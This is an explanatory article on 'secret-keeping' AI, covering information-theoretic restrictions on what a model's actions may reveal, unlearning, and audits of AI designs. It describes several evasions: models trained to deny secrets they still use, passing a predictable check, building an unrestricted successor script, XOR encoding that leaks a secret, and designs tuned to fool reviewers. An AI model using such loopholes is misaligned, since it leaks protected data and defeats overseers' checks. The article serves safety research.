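# Secret-keeping AI: making a model forget or not use protected information

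## What it means for an AI system not to know, or not to use, a fact

A secret-keeping AI is a proposed AI system whose actions carry no information about some chosen fact, the secret. The secret may be a password or public knowledge, such as the human genome. The hope is that some harms require particular knowledge. *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, a rough draft of the idea on the web forum LessWrong, gives the examples of an AI that cannot hack because it cannot use a detailed understanding of network protocols, and one that cannot brainwash anyone because it cannot use human psychology. Other approaches to the same goal include filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, making a trained model forget it, and building systems that contain no model of how people think.

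Suppose an assistant program can see everything on its user's laptop, including each keystroke when the user types a bank password. From then on, the assistant should act as it would have if it had never received those keystrokes. It must not log in to the bank, and the draft also requires it to act as if it did not know other facts that are evidence about the password. If people tend to make passwords out of their pets' names, the dog's name is such a fact, and the assistant would leak information by using it even in a reminder to take the dog to the vet.

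### Four aims

A designer who wants the assistant not to know the password could mean any of four things, and each affects a different part of the system.

The first is exclusion, which keeps the fact from ever reaching the model. The laptop could blank out the password field before the assistant receives the screen. Data filtering excludes general knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, by removing material about the subject from the training data before the model is trained. Removal acts on the model's internals once the fact is already there. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Concept erasure changes the model's internal representations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them.

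Under non-use, the system keeps the fact, but its actions must be the same whatever the secret is. Non-disclosure is a weaker requirement that restricts only what the system says, so the fact may influence what the system does as long as the system does not reveal it. Doctors and bank clerks routinely practise non-disclosure when they act on a diagnosis or an account balance but keep it confidential.

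Non-use and non-disclosure are easy to confuse in a chatbot, whose only actions are words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of language models trained to apply a piece of knowledge in their replies but deny having it. One model gave answers that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. This is a kind of non-disclosure but not non-use, because the secret still shaped the model's ordinary replies, and a careful reader might guess it from them without asking.

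Removal is also confused with suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes methods that eliminate the influence of certain training data on a model from methods that suppress certain outputs. It argues that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can achieve. Many researchers and organisations have assumed that unlearning alone could deal with unwanted outputs in privacy, copyright and safety. The four aims should not be treated as interchangeable either. A system that achieves non-use also achieves non-disclosure, because stating the secret is an action that depends on it. Exclusion and removal achieve non-use only if the system cannot work out the fact from what it still knows.

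### Where a fact sits in a neural network

Removal is hard because of how developers build these systems. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The final output is a probability for every possible next word. The numbers computed along the way are called the network's internal states.

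Training begins with random parameters, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program feeds in a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that came next, and calculates for every parameter whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made that word more probable. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more text. Nobody enters facts directly. If "Paris" keeps following "the capital of France is", training moves the parameters towards values that make "Paris" probable there, but the same parameters also affect countless other predictions. The fact therefore has no separate entry that a developer could delete. The typed password, by contrast, changes no parameters unless someone trains the model on the conversation. It affects only the internal states, and only for as long as the conversation remains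 part of the input.

To check whether a secret is still present, a developer can train a second model, an adversary, to recover it from the first model's internal states or outputs. In the password case, the adversary would be trained to predict the passwords from internal states recorded in many conversations, with the true passwords supplied. Developers can also train the two models against each other, so that the first model learns to produce internal states from which the adversary predicts poorly. An adversary that beats chance on new conversations proves that the information is there, but a failure doesn't prove that it is gone, because a larger or differently trained adversary might still find it.

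In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a language model acting as an auditor, much like an adversary, used various techniques to guess the secrets of the models that denied their knowledge. Prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the opening words of a reply and the model completes it, revealing the secret, worked best in all the settings. Techniques that read the models' internal states also consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but by less. One of these, the logit lens, converts the states of intermediate layers into next-word predictions. Another uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a state down into separate features. The researchers made these models as a testbed, so the result doesn't measure how well other models keep secrets, but it does show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know something.

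### Measuring dependence in bits

Probability theory gives a sharper definition of non-use than "acts as if it had not seen the password". The definition starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be, including what the password is. A prior assigns each world a probability before the system has observed anything. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each world. The designer discards the many policies that are physically impossible because they would have the system act on information that it does not have or will never get. An ordinary AI of this kind then chooses the remaining policy with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is and the expectation is its average over the worlds, weighted by the prior. A policy restriction is a further condition that a policy must meet to be chosen, regardless of its expected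 utility. For a secret-keeping AI, the condition is that the mutual information between its actions and the secret is zero.

Mutual information builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a secret S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose the password is either "maple" or "cedar", with equal probability. The entropy is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, H(S|A), is the uncertainty about the secret that remains on average for someone who has seen the action A. Mutual information is the difference:

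I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Suppose the assistant types one of the two words into the bank's login page, and its policy is to type the correct one nine times out of ten. An onlooker who sees it type "maple" gives "maple" a 0.9 probability of being correct. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits, so the action has revealed about 0.531 bits. A policy that always types the correct word reveals the whole bit, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time reveals only 0.029 bits. A policy that tosses a coin reveals nothing, because the typed word is then independent of the correct one, and mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

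An assistant can sometimes guess a password from the prior alone. Suppose nine users in ten choose "maple". A policy of always typing "maple", whatever keys the user pressed, has zero mutual information with the password and still gets into nine accounts in ten. Zero mutual information stops the assistant from exploiting what it saw, but not from making a good guess that anybody with the same prior could have made.

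### The spirit of a restriction

The idea that safe behaviour might be behaviour that reveals nothing predates the password example. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, sponsored a retreat for the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong to think of ways to control AI. MIRI reported that he produced sixteen ideas of varying usefulness. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) also listed the standard objections that defeat most such proposals, including that a restriction encourages an AI to hack it rather than obey it. *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which Armstrong posted on 9 March 2015, tried to overcome that objection.

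His example is a child whom a parent has sent to play quietly, with a warning that the parent will be checking. The child knows that the parent looks in briefly at midnight and then goes away. The child could play quietly the whole time, or make as much noise as possible until 23:59, fall silent for two minutes, and start again. Both strategies pass the check, but the second reveals far more about what the check was. It would also become pointless if the parent dropped the rule, whereas quiet play would still make sense. If the parent were equally likely to look in at midnight or at two, an observer would learn one bit about the rule from the timing of the noisy child's silence, and none from a child who played quietly throughout.

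In Armstrong's formal version, one AI builds a second AI and chooses that AI's motivation and initial evidence. The second AI obeys the spirit of a restriction if it meets three conditions. First, it does not trigger the restriction. Second, its motivation, evidence and expected utility would be much the same if the restriction were absent or slightly different. Third, someone who knew its design, motivation and evidence would find it very difficult to deduce the restriction. A reader restated this as a limit on the mutual information between the restriction and the first AI's choices, treating both as random variables. Those choices then cannot change much with the restriction, so they have to satisfy many possible restrictions at once. Another reader made the same point with the example of the child, who should imagine checks at 11:59, 11:58 and so on, and would end up quiet all night.

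The proposal did not last, and its faults are relevant to secret-keeping in general. An action can reveal nothing about the restriction and still be harmful; Armstrong's own example was blowing up the planet. The scheme also depends on which alternatives the onlooker considers. One commenter argued that if the only question is whether the restriction exists, the AI satisfies it in every case and the designers gain nothing beyond the restriction itself. With a broader range of candidates, the scheme looked no better to him than an AI that cares about an unknown requirement drawn from that range. Armstrong then added that a rule that all paperclips must contain gold could turn into a rule about their commercial value, or into a rule against purifying the iron, so that a few gold atoms remain. Both readings seem valid, and they lead to very different factories. He told the commenter that the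 approach seemed "very wobbly", and he recorded "big doubts" about it in the index of his ideas.

### Ignoring influence and ignoring information

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor worked on a neighbouring problem: how to make an AI pursue a goal while disregarding one particular way of reaching it. Their post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, was online by April 2016; Olah had the idea and Taylor helped to formalise it. One of their examples is an AI that wants a large reward signal but should take no interest in rewriting the program that calculates the reward. Let A be the AI's action, B the variable to ignore (the program), and C the outcome, with utility U(C). Write d for the probabilities with which the AI actually takes its various actions, and d′ for some alternative set of probabilities. The AI then scores the alternative by

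v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and "do" marks a variable that is set from outside rather than merely observed. The key step is to use two actions. The real action A determines B. The alternative action A′ then determines the outcome with B already fixed, so no alternative can gain by changing B. The AI's behaviour d is optimal when no alternative behaviour d′ scores higher against d.

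Olah and Taylor apply this to an AI with a shutdown button. The AI can shut down at once; press the button itself and then shut down; make ten paperclips, which leads the humans to press the button; or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, utility is 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions. An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. If the button is instead the ignored variable, and p is the probability that somebody presses it, shutting down at once scores 10p, pressing the button 5p, making ten paperclips 10(1 − p), and destroying the button 9(1 − p). No single action is stable. The only stable behaviour is a mixture of shutting down at once and making ten paperclips, which score equally at p = ½, so the AI chooses each half the time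 and never presses or destroys the button. Its calculated score is 5, but its real utility is always 0, because the humans press the button exactly when it has made paperclips.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, written in response, proposes a simpler method, which is to give B a fixed probability distribution that does not depend on the action. A later comment on that note describes a way to exploit this method. The AI enters a lottery and arranges for somebody to press the button unless it wins, so an unpressed button means that it won. The AI's calculation still gives "unpressed" its old fixed probability, so the calculated chance of winning is large, and an AI designed to take no interest in the button has a reason to use it.

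All of this concerns an AI's influence on a variable, whereas the typed password concerns information about one. A farmer uses a weather forecast without trying to change the weather. A case from the discussion under Olah and Taylor's post separates the two. Somebody tosses a fair coin, the AI sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are worth α if the button is pressed, staples are worth β if it is not, and everything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Under the formula, though, an AI with α greater than β always makes paperclips, because the coin it has seen is no evidence about the coin in the imagined world where B is drawn afresh. One reader thought the formula was right to do this, since the coin affects the payoff only through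 the button. The commenter who devised the case wanted an AI that could notice signs of an approaching shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to bring the shutdown about or prevent it.

The formula also doesn't make the AI ignore the button once it can see it. In one commenter's solution to a ten-step version of the game, the AI sometimes makes eight paperclips, sees that the humans have pressed the button, and stops. If the button were replaced with a password, such an AI would have no reason to talk its user into changing the password, but it would be free to type in a password it had seen. A secret-keeping assistant, by contrast, may influence the password, for example by advising every user to choose a longer one, but nothing it does may depend on what the password is.

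## The case for allowing only policies that reveal nothing about the secret

Donald Hobson's *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, posted on LessWrong on 24 January 2021, proposes restricting only the AI's behaviour. A developer who wants to delete a password from a neural network must first find where it is stored, and one who relies on the AI's good intentions must first instil them. A rule that makes the AI's actions independent of the password requires neither. If the policy satisfies the rule, an onlooker who starts from the same prior and sees only the actions learns nothing about the password, however clever the onlooker or the AI may be.

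### How the AI chooses

Let W be the set of possible worlds, p(w) the prior probability of world w, and U(w, a) the utility of taking action a in that world. A policy P gives action a the probability P(a|w) in world w, and its expected utility is

EU(P) = Σ_w p(w) Σ_a P(a|w) U(w, a)

Hobson writes Π for the set of policies the AI may choose from, after physical limits and an artificial limit, the designer's test, have removed the rest. Some of the physical limits come from how the system is built. If two parts of a system cannot exchange messages, they cannot carry out a policy that requires messages between them. An AI on a reversible computer, which never destroys information, can carry out only one-to-one functions.

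A function s represents the secret by sorting the worlds into groups, one for each value the secret could have. In principle, the secret can be any feature of the world, but bigger secrets require more of the prior. Hobson expects that keeping the human genome secret would rule out a lot of biochemistry. It also requires a prior that includes worlds where people have other genomes and specifies what else differs in them.

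### The formula in the post

The post admits a policy to Π only if

E[U(w, P(w)) | s(w) = t]

is the same for every value t of the secret. Hobson then restates this as zero mutual information between the AI's actions and the secret. The two conditions are not equivalent, and the two-password example is enough to separate them. Suppose "maple" and "cedar" are equally likely, logging in is worth 1, and failing to log in is worth 0. An assistant that saw the keystrokes and always types the correct password scores 1 if the password is "maple" and 1 if it is "cedar". It passes the printed test, although its action gives away the whole bit. An assistant that types "maple" regardless gives away nothing, but it scores 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so it fails. The formula therefore lets in exactly the assistant that it was supposed to keep out.

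The condition should compare how often the AI takes each action, not how well it does. For every action a,

Σ_w p(w | s(w) = t) P(a|w)

should have the same value for every t that has a positive probability. The sum is the probability of the action given that the secret is t, averaged over everything else that could vary. If it does not change with t, the action and the secret are independent, and their mutual information is zero. Hobson probably meant this, since deleting U from his formula leaves the average of P(w), which is a distribution over actions. The comments under the post concern only a misspelling of "secret", so nobody there pointed out the slip.

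A month earlier, *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) had used the same quantity in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Its policy maximises total reward subject to I(aₜ; uₜ) < εₜ, where aₜ is the action at step t, uₜ is the sensitive part of the world's state at that step, and εₜ is a tolerance. One example is an assistant that makes appointments and sends emails without revealing its owner's relationship status. A limit on mutual information covers all eavesdroppers, because no amount of computing power can extract more information from an action than it contains. *adaPARL* (2023) applies a similar penalty to systems that respond to a person's private state, such as their mood or location, and treats the system's actions as a side channel through which that state leaks. Both papers rely on training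 to enforce the limit, which is harder than specifying it.

Cundy and Ermon also explain why an AI can reveal a sensitive variable even when that variable is hidden from it. A program that assigns workplace shifts may have no access to medical records, but it will have data on each employee's availability and performance, which are correlated with health. The assignments can then reveal who is ill.

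### A burglar at a three-digit lock

Such correlations lead to an odd result in one of Hobson's own examples. The secret is the three-digit combination of a door lock. In every world in the prior, a burglar tries the combinations from 000 upwards, stops once he gets in, and gives up after 500. The burglar is therefore in the house if and only if the combination is 500 or lower, so the AI cannot acknowledge him without revealing that it is.

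The figures here are not from the post. If all 1,000 combinations are equally likely, the secret has an entropy of log₂ 1000, or about 9.966 bits. Suppose the AI calls the police exactly when there is a burglar in the house. An onlooker is left with 501 possible combinations after a call and 499 after no call. The remaining uncertainty averages about 8.966 bits, so the AI has leaked almost exactly one bit. To leak nothing, it must call equally often whether or not there is a burglar, even if it has never seen the combination.

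Hobson fixes this by adding worlds in which the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501. Suppose the burglar is equally likely to work up or down. If the combination is 500 or lower, the burglar gets in only by working up, and if it is higher, only by working down. The chance that a burglar is in the house is now ½ whatever the combination, so a call to the police leaks 0 bits and the AI can make it.

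The balance has to be exact, which the post does not mention. Let q be the probability that the burglar works upwards, and suppose the AI sees only whether somebody is in the house. It calls the police with probability c₁ if so and c₀ if not. The overall probability of a call is

qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀ for a low combination, and (1 − q)c₁ + qc₀ for a high one.

These are equal only if q = ½ or c₁ = c₀. With q at 0.9, an AI that calls exactly when there is a burglar leaks about 0.531 bits. With q at 0.501, it leaks about three millionths of a bit, but under the strict condition it must still ignore the burglar completely. Hobson points out that very improbable worlds have little effect on the choices of an AI with a bounded utility function. That holds for its choice within Π, but a tiny shift in the prior can change which policies Π contains. A tolerance such as Cundy and Ermon's εₜ removes this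 sudden jump by permitting a small leak.

Even with the extra worlds, the AI could tell the police that there is a burglar, but not how long he spent at the door. If it reports how many attempts he needed, an onlooker can narrow the combination down to at most two candidates. A policy of reporting either the number of attempts or that nobody got in leaks about 5.49 bits on average if burglars only work upward through the combinations, and 4.48 bits if they are equally likely to work upward or downward.

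### Flatland

Hobson gives a more extreme example of a bad prior. The secret is the design of the latest superweapon, and most of the worlds in the prior are "flatlands" with completely different physics, where the superweapon works on different principles. Any action that shows knowledge of ordinary physics is evidence that the real world is not a flatland, and therefore evidence about the weapon, so an AI required to reveal nothing about the weapon could not competently design a bridge.

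Suppose that flatlands have 90 per cent of the prior probability, and that anyone who saw the weapon's design could tell which physics it was for. An AI that builds a different sort of bridge under each physics then leaks about 0.469 bits about the design, which is the entropy of a 90–10 split. But engineers already know which physics their world has. The conditional mutual information I(S;A|K) is the information that the action A gives about the secret S to an onlooker who already knows K. Here K is the physics, and the bridge gives such an onlooker zero bits about the design. An AI that avoids the 0.469-bit leak is keeping the secret from an imaginary onlooker who shares its strange prior, and it gives up using its knowledge of physics to do so.

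### A secret made for the purpose

According to Hobson, one use that seems to avoid these problems is to create a secret with no natural connection to anything. The designer starts from a wide set of worlds, possibly all computable ones, and rescales the prior so that every value of the secret is equally likely. A quantum random number generator then picks the value for the real world. Any part of the world that the designer changes according to this number becomes "semi-invisible" to the AI. If the designer locks the number in a vault or deletes it, the AI acts like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

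He doesn't say what the semi-invisible part might be, but it could be an inspection. Suppose a random bit decides whether auditors visit on Monday or on Tuesday. The AI can take into account that they will come, but each course of action over the two days must have the same probability whichever day they visit. It therefore can't behave well only while the auditors are in the room, even if it sees them arrive. Armstrong's noisy child, who fell silent only for the parent's midnight visit, would break this rule.

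The rescaling changes the ranking of the allowed policies but not which policies are allowed. The condition compares the AI's behaviour under different values of the secret, so the probabilities of those values do not matter as long as none is zero. When nine users in ten choose "maple", always typing "maple" has an expected utility of 0.9. Under a uniform prior it has an expected utility of 0.5, and the random number generator ensures that the uniform prior is correct.

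### Building a successor

A well-chosen prior doesn't prevent the AI from building something without the restriction. Hobson warns that a secret-keeping AI is not stable under self-modification. Unless the secret concerns programming, an AI that can rewrite itself will turn itself into an ordinary AI that doesn't yet know the secret but can learn it.

The reason is clearest before the user has typed anything. If "maple" and "cedar" are equally likely, the assistant's own login attempts have an expected utility of ½. It could instead write an unrestricted program that reads the keystrokes and logs in with them, which has an expected utility of 1. It writes the same program whichever password the user is about to type, so this action has zero mutual information with the password and the policy belongs to Π. The assistant adopts this policy because its expected utility is higher. The assistant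 does not have to rewrite itself, since a short script that copies keystrokes into the bank's login page would work. The condition covers only the assistant's own actions and treats what the script does later as part of the world.

A designer could count the output of every program the AI writes among the AI's actions, but would then have to decide which parts of the world count as the AI's products, and Hobson does not propose a way to do this. A ban on preparing the world in advance would go too far. It would stop the shift scheduler in Cundy and Ermon's example from buying assistive equipment that lets employees work regardless of their medical condition, after which the scheduler no longer needs to consider their health. The random secret does not help either, because whenever the random number affects something that matters to the AI's utility, an unrestricted successor is again worth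 more.

### The XOR trick

Hobson later added another loophole to the post that doesn't require a successor. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. Here 0 stands for "maple" and 1 for "cedar". Somebody tosses a fair coin in public, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and the AI writes down secret ⊕ coin.

| Secret | Coin | AI writes |
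|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AI writes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whichever password is correct, so the mutual information I(S;A) is 0 bits and the policy is allowed. But anyone who saw the coin toss can recover the secret by XORing the result with the written digit, so I(S;A|C) is 1 bit, where C is the result of the toss. In cryptography, this method is called a one-time pad. The AI must not also write down C, because the two digits together would reveal the secret, but it doesn't need to if the toss is public.

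With a little equipment, the trick removes the restriction altogether. Hobson observes that adding a source of randomness to the input and an XOR to the output turns a secret-keeping AI into a normal one. Suppose an unrestricted AI would send a certain string of bits to a machine. The secret-keeping AI sends the XOR of that string with an equally long string of random bits, and a device in front of the machine XORs it with the same random bits, which restores the original. The string the AI sends is random whatever the secret is, yet the machine does exactly what an unrestricted AI would have made it do.

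A limit that applies to each action separately is even easier to evade. The AI could write the coin in one message and secret ⊕ coin in the next. Each message on its own is a fair coin toss, but together they give away the bit. Cundy and Ermon list several versions of their limit, which differ in what the eavesdropper sees and wants to know:

I(aₜ; uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ; uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ; τᵤ) ≤ I(τₐ, τₓ; τᵤ)

Here τₐ is the sequence of actions, τᵤ the sequence of sensitive states, and τₓ the sequence of everything else in the world's state. Their main limit is on the leftmost quantity, which is zero for the pair of messages. An eavesdropper who sees all the actions would detect the leak from the two messages together. But if the AI never writes the coin down, only the rightmost quantity captures the leak, because it assumes the eavesdropper also sees the coin.

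### The proposed repair

Hobson suggests that "maybe a better condition" would be for the output to carry no information about the secret even when conditioned on an arbitrary function f of the input, so that I(S; A | f) = 0 for every f. The coin is part of the input, so one such function returns the coin, and the condition therefore rules out the XOR trick.

Taken literally, the requirement also rules out a weather report. Suppose the password S is a single bit, and let X be 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry, with equal probability and independently of S. The assistant has seen both and writes X. Now suppose someone already knows f = S ⊕ X. On its own, f reveals nothing about the password, since it is 0 half the time for either value of S. Once the assistant reports X, this person can compute f ⊕ X, which is the password. Given f, the report reveals 1 bit about the password, so the assistant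 may not make it.

The post does not examine this consequence, which extends far beyond the weather. If the input contains any evidence about the secret, the only policy that passes for every f is one that ignores the input completely. To see why, suppose the assistant's response varies with the input. Then some two inputs differ both in what they imply about the secret and in how the assistant responds. To find them, start with any two inputs that get different responses. If both imply the same thing about the secret, add a third input that implies something else. The response to the third must differ from the response to at least one of the first two, and those two inputs form the required pair. Now let f report only whether the input belongs to this pair. For somebody who knows that it does, the assistant's response is evidence about which of the two inputs occurred, and therefore about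 the secret.

*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) describes a parallel result about fairness. Group parity requires a system to select members of different groups at the same rate, but every system violates it for some subpopulation. Suppose an employer hires every applicant with a degree and nobody else, and that degrees are equally common among female and male applicants. The employer then hires women and men at the same rate. But among women with degrees and men without them, it hires every woman and no man. Membership of this odd subpopulation has the same role as f in the weather example, and the disparity within it is hardly a reason to accuse the employer of discrimination.

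### Saying what the onlooker knows

A usable condition must therefore specify in advance what the onlooker already knows, K, and require I(S;A|K) = 0. If K is the coin, the condition forbids the XOR trick and permits the weather report.

It can also relax the original rule. Suppose a user's dog is equally likely to be called Maple or Cedar, and nine users in ten choose the dog's name as their password. A reminder to take Maple to the vet leaks roughly 0.531 bits about the password to a stranger but nothing to a relative who already knows the dog's name. If K includes the name, the assistant can send the reminder. But if K omits something the onlooker knows, the AI can leak the secret without breaking the rule. For example, if the onlooker knows whether it is raining and K leaves out the weather, the AI can use the rain in place of a coin flip to encode the secret in a message the onlooker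 can decode.

### Dwork and Naor's impossibility result

Work on statistical databases suggests that a designer cannot avoid choosing K by demanding safety against every onlooker. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard against people with outside knowledge.

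A parable about the radio presenter Terry Gross illustrates the idea. Suppose her exact height is private, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody hears that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them fairly little on its own, but they can work out her height by looking up the average. The database reveals her height in this way even if she isn't in it.

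The proof replaces the height with any secret y that is ℓ bits long. Let w be the string of answers that a user can learn from the database and could not have predicted. A randomness extractor is a function that uses a random seed to turn an unpredictable string into a shorter one whose bits are almost perfectly random. Somebody who has the data computes r = Ext(w, seed) and prepares the side information

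z = (seed, y ⊕ r)

On its own z is almost worthless, because y ⊕ r looks like random bits whatever y is. A user of the database learns w, applies the extractor to get r, and recovers y. The user's chance of finding the secret exceeds that of somebody who has only z by at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

where γ is the chance that there is no secret of that length to find, μ is the best chance of finding one from the database without side information, and ε measures the extractor's imperfection. Dwork and Naor do not work through an example, but their conditions allow the following one. For a 20-bit secret and an ε of about 0.001, it is enough for the answers to contain 80 bits of min-entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the most probable value. If γ is 0 and μ is 0.001, the gap is about 0.998.

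The impossibility still holds when the answers are noisy. If each user sees only an approximate version of w, whoever prepares z can use a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same r from any two strings that are close enough. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, note that the impossibility holds even if everybody shares one fixed prior. A designer who avoids flatlands by choosing a sensible prior would therefore still have to deal with side information.

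The weather report is a one-bit version of this construction, with S ⊕ X as the side information. It reverses the XOR trick, in which the AI publishes the encrypted secret and the onlooker already has the key. In the proof, the onlooker already has the encrypted secret, and the database publishes the key as a seemingly harmless statistic. Encryption normally works because the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork and Naor explain that a database lacks this advantage because its legitimate user and its adversary are the same person. The same is true of an assistant that must help its user while keeping a secret from that user.

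*Inferential or Differential* (2012) objects to the parable. It argues that how far somebody's height departs from the average is already sensitive information to a human adversary, whatever the average is. This complaint is fair about the Terry Gross example but not about the theorem, since y ⊕ r reveals almost nothing about y. A stronger objection to the theorem's practical importance is that somebody must prepare z, and anyone who knows enough to do so could pass on the secret instead. Dwork and Naor themselves call their adversary "arguably contrived" and do not want researchers to abandon work on limiting disclosure. This is less reassuring for the designer of an AI, because an AI whose expected utility rises when the secret gets out can do the preparation itself, as it does in the XOR trick.

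*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) presents the result as a dichotomy in which a database's output either is independent of the data or violates Dalenius's condition when combined with some side information. Under a literal reading of Hobson's repair, an assistant likewise either ignores its input or fails the test.

### Weaker guarantees

One response is to allow some leakage and protect only what is hard to guess. Saeidian and colleagues use a measure called pointwise maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output raises the probability of any value of the secret:

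ℓ(S → a) = log maxₛ p(s|a) / p(s)

If this never exceeds a limit ε, no single output can make an onlooker certain of any feature of the secret with min-entropy above ε. That holds for every onlooker who considers the same values of the secret possible, whatever their prior or side information.

In the lock example with upward burglars only, this gives a more sensible answer than Hobson's condition. A call to the police raises the probability of each remaining combination by a factor of 1000/501, or 0.997 bits, and the absence of a call raises it by 1000/499, or 1.003 bits. A limit of 1.01 bits would therefore let the AI call the police. An onlooker would learn for certain whether the combination is above 500, a feature with a min-entropy of only 0.997 bits, but could not learn the combination itself, which has a min-entropy of 9.966 bits. Repetition weakens this guarantee because leakage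 can grow in proportion to the number of outputs. In the worst case, ten actions that each leak one bit could reveal the whole combination.

Dwork and Naor favour differential privacy, which compares two databases instead of an onlooker's beliefs before and after. Let D₁ and D₂ be databases that differ in at most one record, and let M be the program that answers questions about them. For every set R of possible outputs, differential privacy requires

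Pr[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ R]

A differentially private program is almost as likely to reveal any given thing without a person's record as with it. Someone may still work out Terry Gross's height, but not because her record was included.

For the assistant, the corresponding rule would hold the rest of the input fixed and require nearly the same behaviour for every password the user might have typed. This correctly handles both cases that caused trouble for the repair, without requiring the designer to specify K. If the coin is fixed and the password changes, the digit in the XOR trick changes too, so the rule forbids the trick. The weather report stays the same, so the rule allows it. But the rule does not protect against inference from correlated facts. The assistant could use the dog's name to guess the password, and the shift scheduler could go on revealing who is ill.

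Differential privacy is also a poor fit for general knowledge. One record can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, and for a group of c records this limit grows to e^(εc). If ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability by at most about 11 per cent, but a hundred records can multiply it by up to about 22,000. A typed password may appear in only one record, whereas the facts of human psychology appear in so many books and conversations that the guarantee would barely limit what a model reveals about them.

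## The case for building systems that do not model humans

Such rules do little to protect facts as widespread as those of human psychology, so a developer could instead try exclusion by building a system that never learns how people think. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for this in their early 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean, roughly, any part of a system that predicts or imitates how people think, judge or behave.

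Nobody can write down everything that people want from an AI, so most practical safety proposals have the system learn it from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant listed five research programmes that build human modelling into their basic setup. They did not ask anyone to abandon these programmes, and they said that their arguments against human modelling were not decisive. They wanted researchers to also try concrete designs without human models, since most of the existing work was theoretical. They advised designers to decide early whether to model humans, and then either to do it very well or, if they think it a mistake, not to do it at all.

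### The independent audit

The main example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its makers are not sure it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from an invented city and then from some stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and performance figures. The makers must now decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

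Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the AGI's transit designs more if it had no human model. The reviewers can check only whether a design looks good to them, and some bad designs look good. A system that has learned what reviewers approve of can aim for those designs, while one that knows about transit but not about reviewers cannot. If a bad design that looks good is easier to find than a good one, a system searching for approval may well choose the bad one. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less it reflects what the student knows.

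The argument, stated in terms of mutual information, is that when a system uses a human model, its outputs carry more information about the auditing process (human judgement), which makes the audit less independent.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a transit design can have ten kinds of serious flaw, and the reviewers overlook exactly one kind, with each kind equally likely to be their blind spot. Half of all designs are good, and the reviewers approve all of those. Each bad design has one flaw. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, the flaw falls in their blind spot one time in ten. If the system has a model of them, suppose that this happens eight times in ten, and that the other nine kinds of flaw share the remaining cases equally. When a fraction f of bad designs gets past the reviewers, Bayes' rule gives

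P(good | approved) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f)

| | No human model | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad designs that the reviewers approve | 10% | 80% |
| Mutual information between flaw and blind spot | 0 bits | 1.97 bits |
| Chance that an approved design is good | 91% | 56% |

Both systems produce equally good designs on average, but approval is strong evidence that a design is good if the system doesn't model humans, and almost no evidence if it does. A human model might well improve the designs, since the system would know more about passengers. But that system would have to get eight designs in nine right before review for its approved designs to be as trustworthy as the other's.

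The table measures information about the reviewers' mistakes. A useful system must have some information about their judgement as a whole, because competent reviewers approve of good designs. Garrabrant later said he had not meant plain mutual information to be the test of whether a system models humans, and that the right concept might not exist yet. Hobson suggested to him that the right concept would be closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts.

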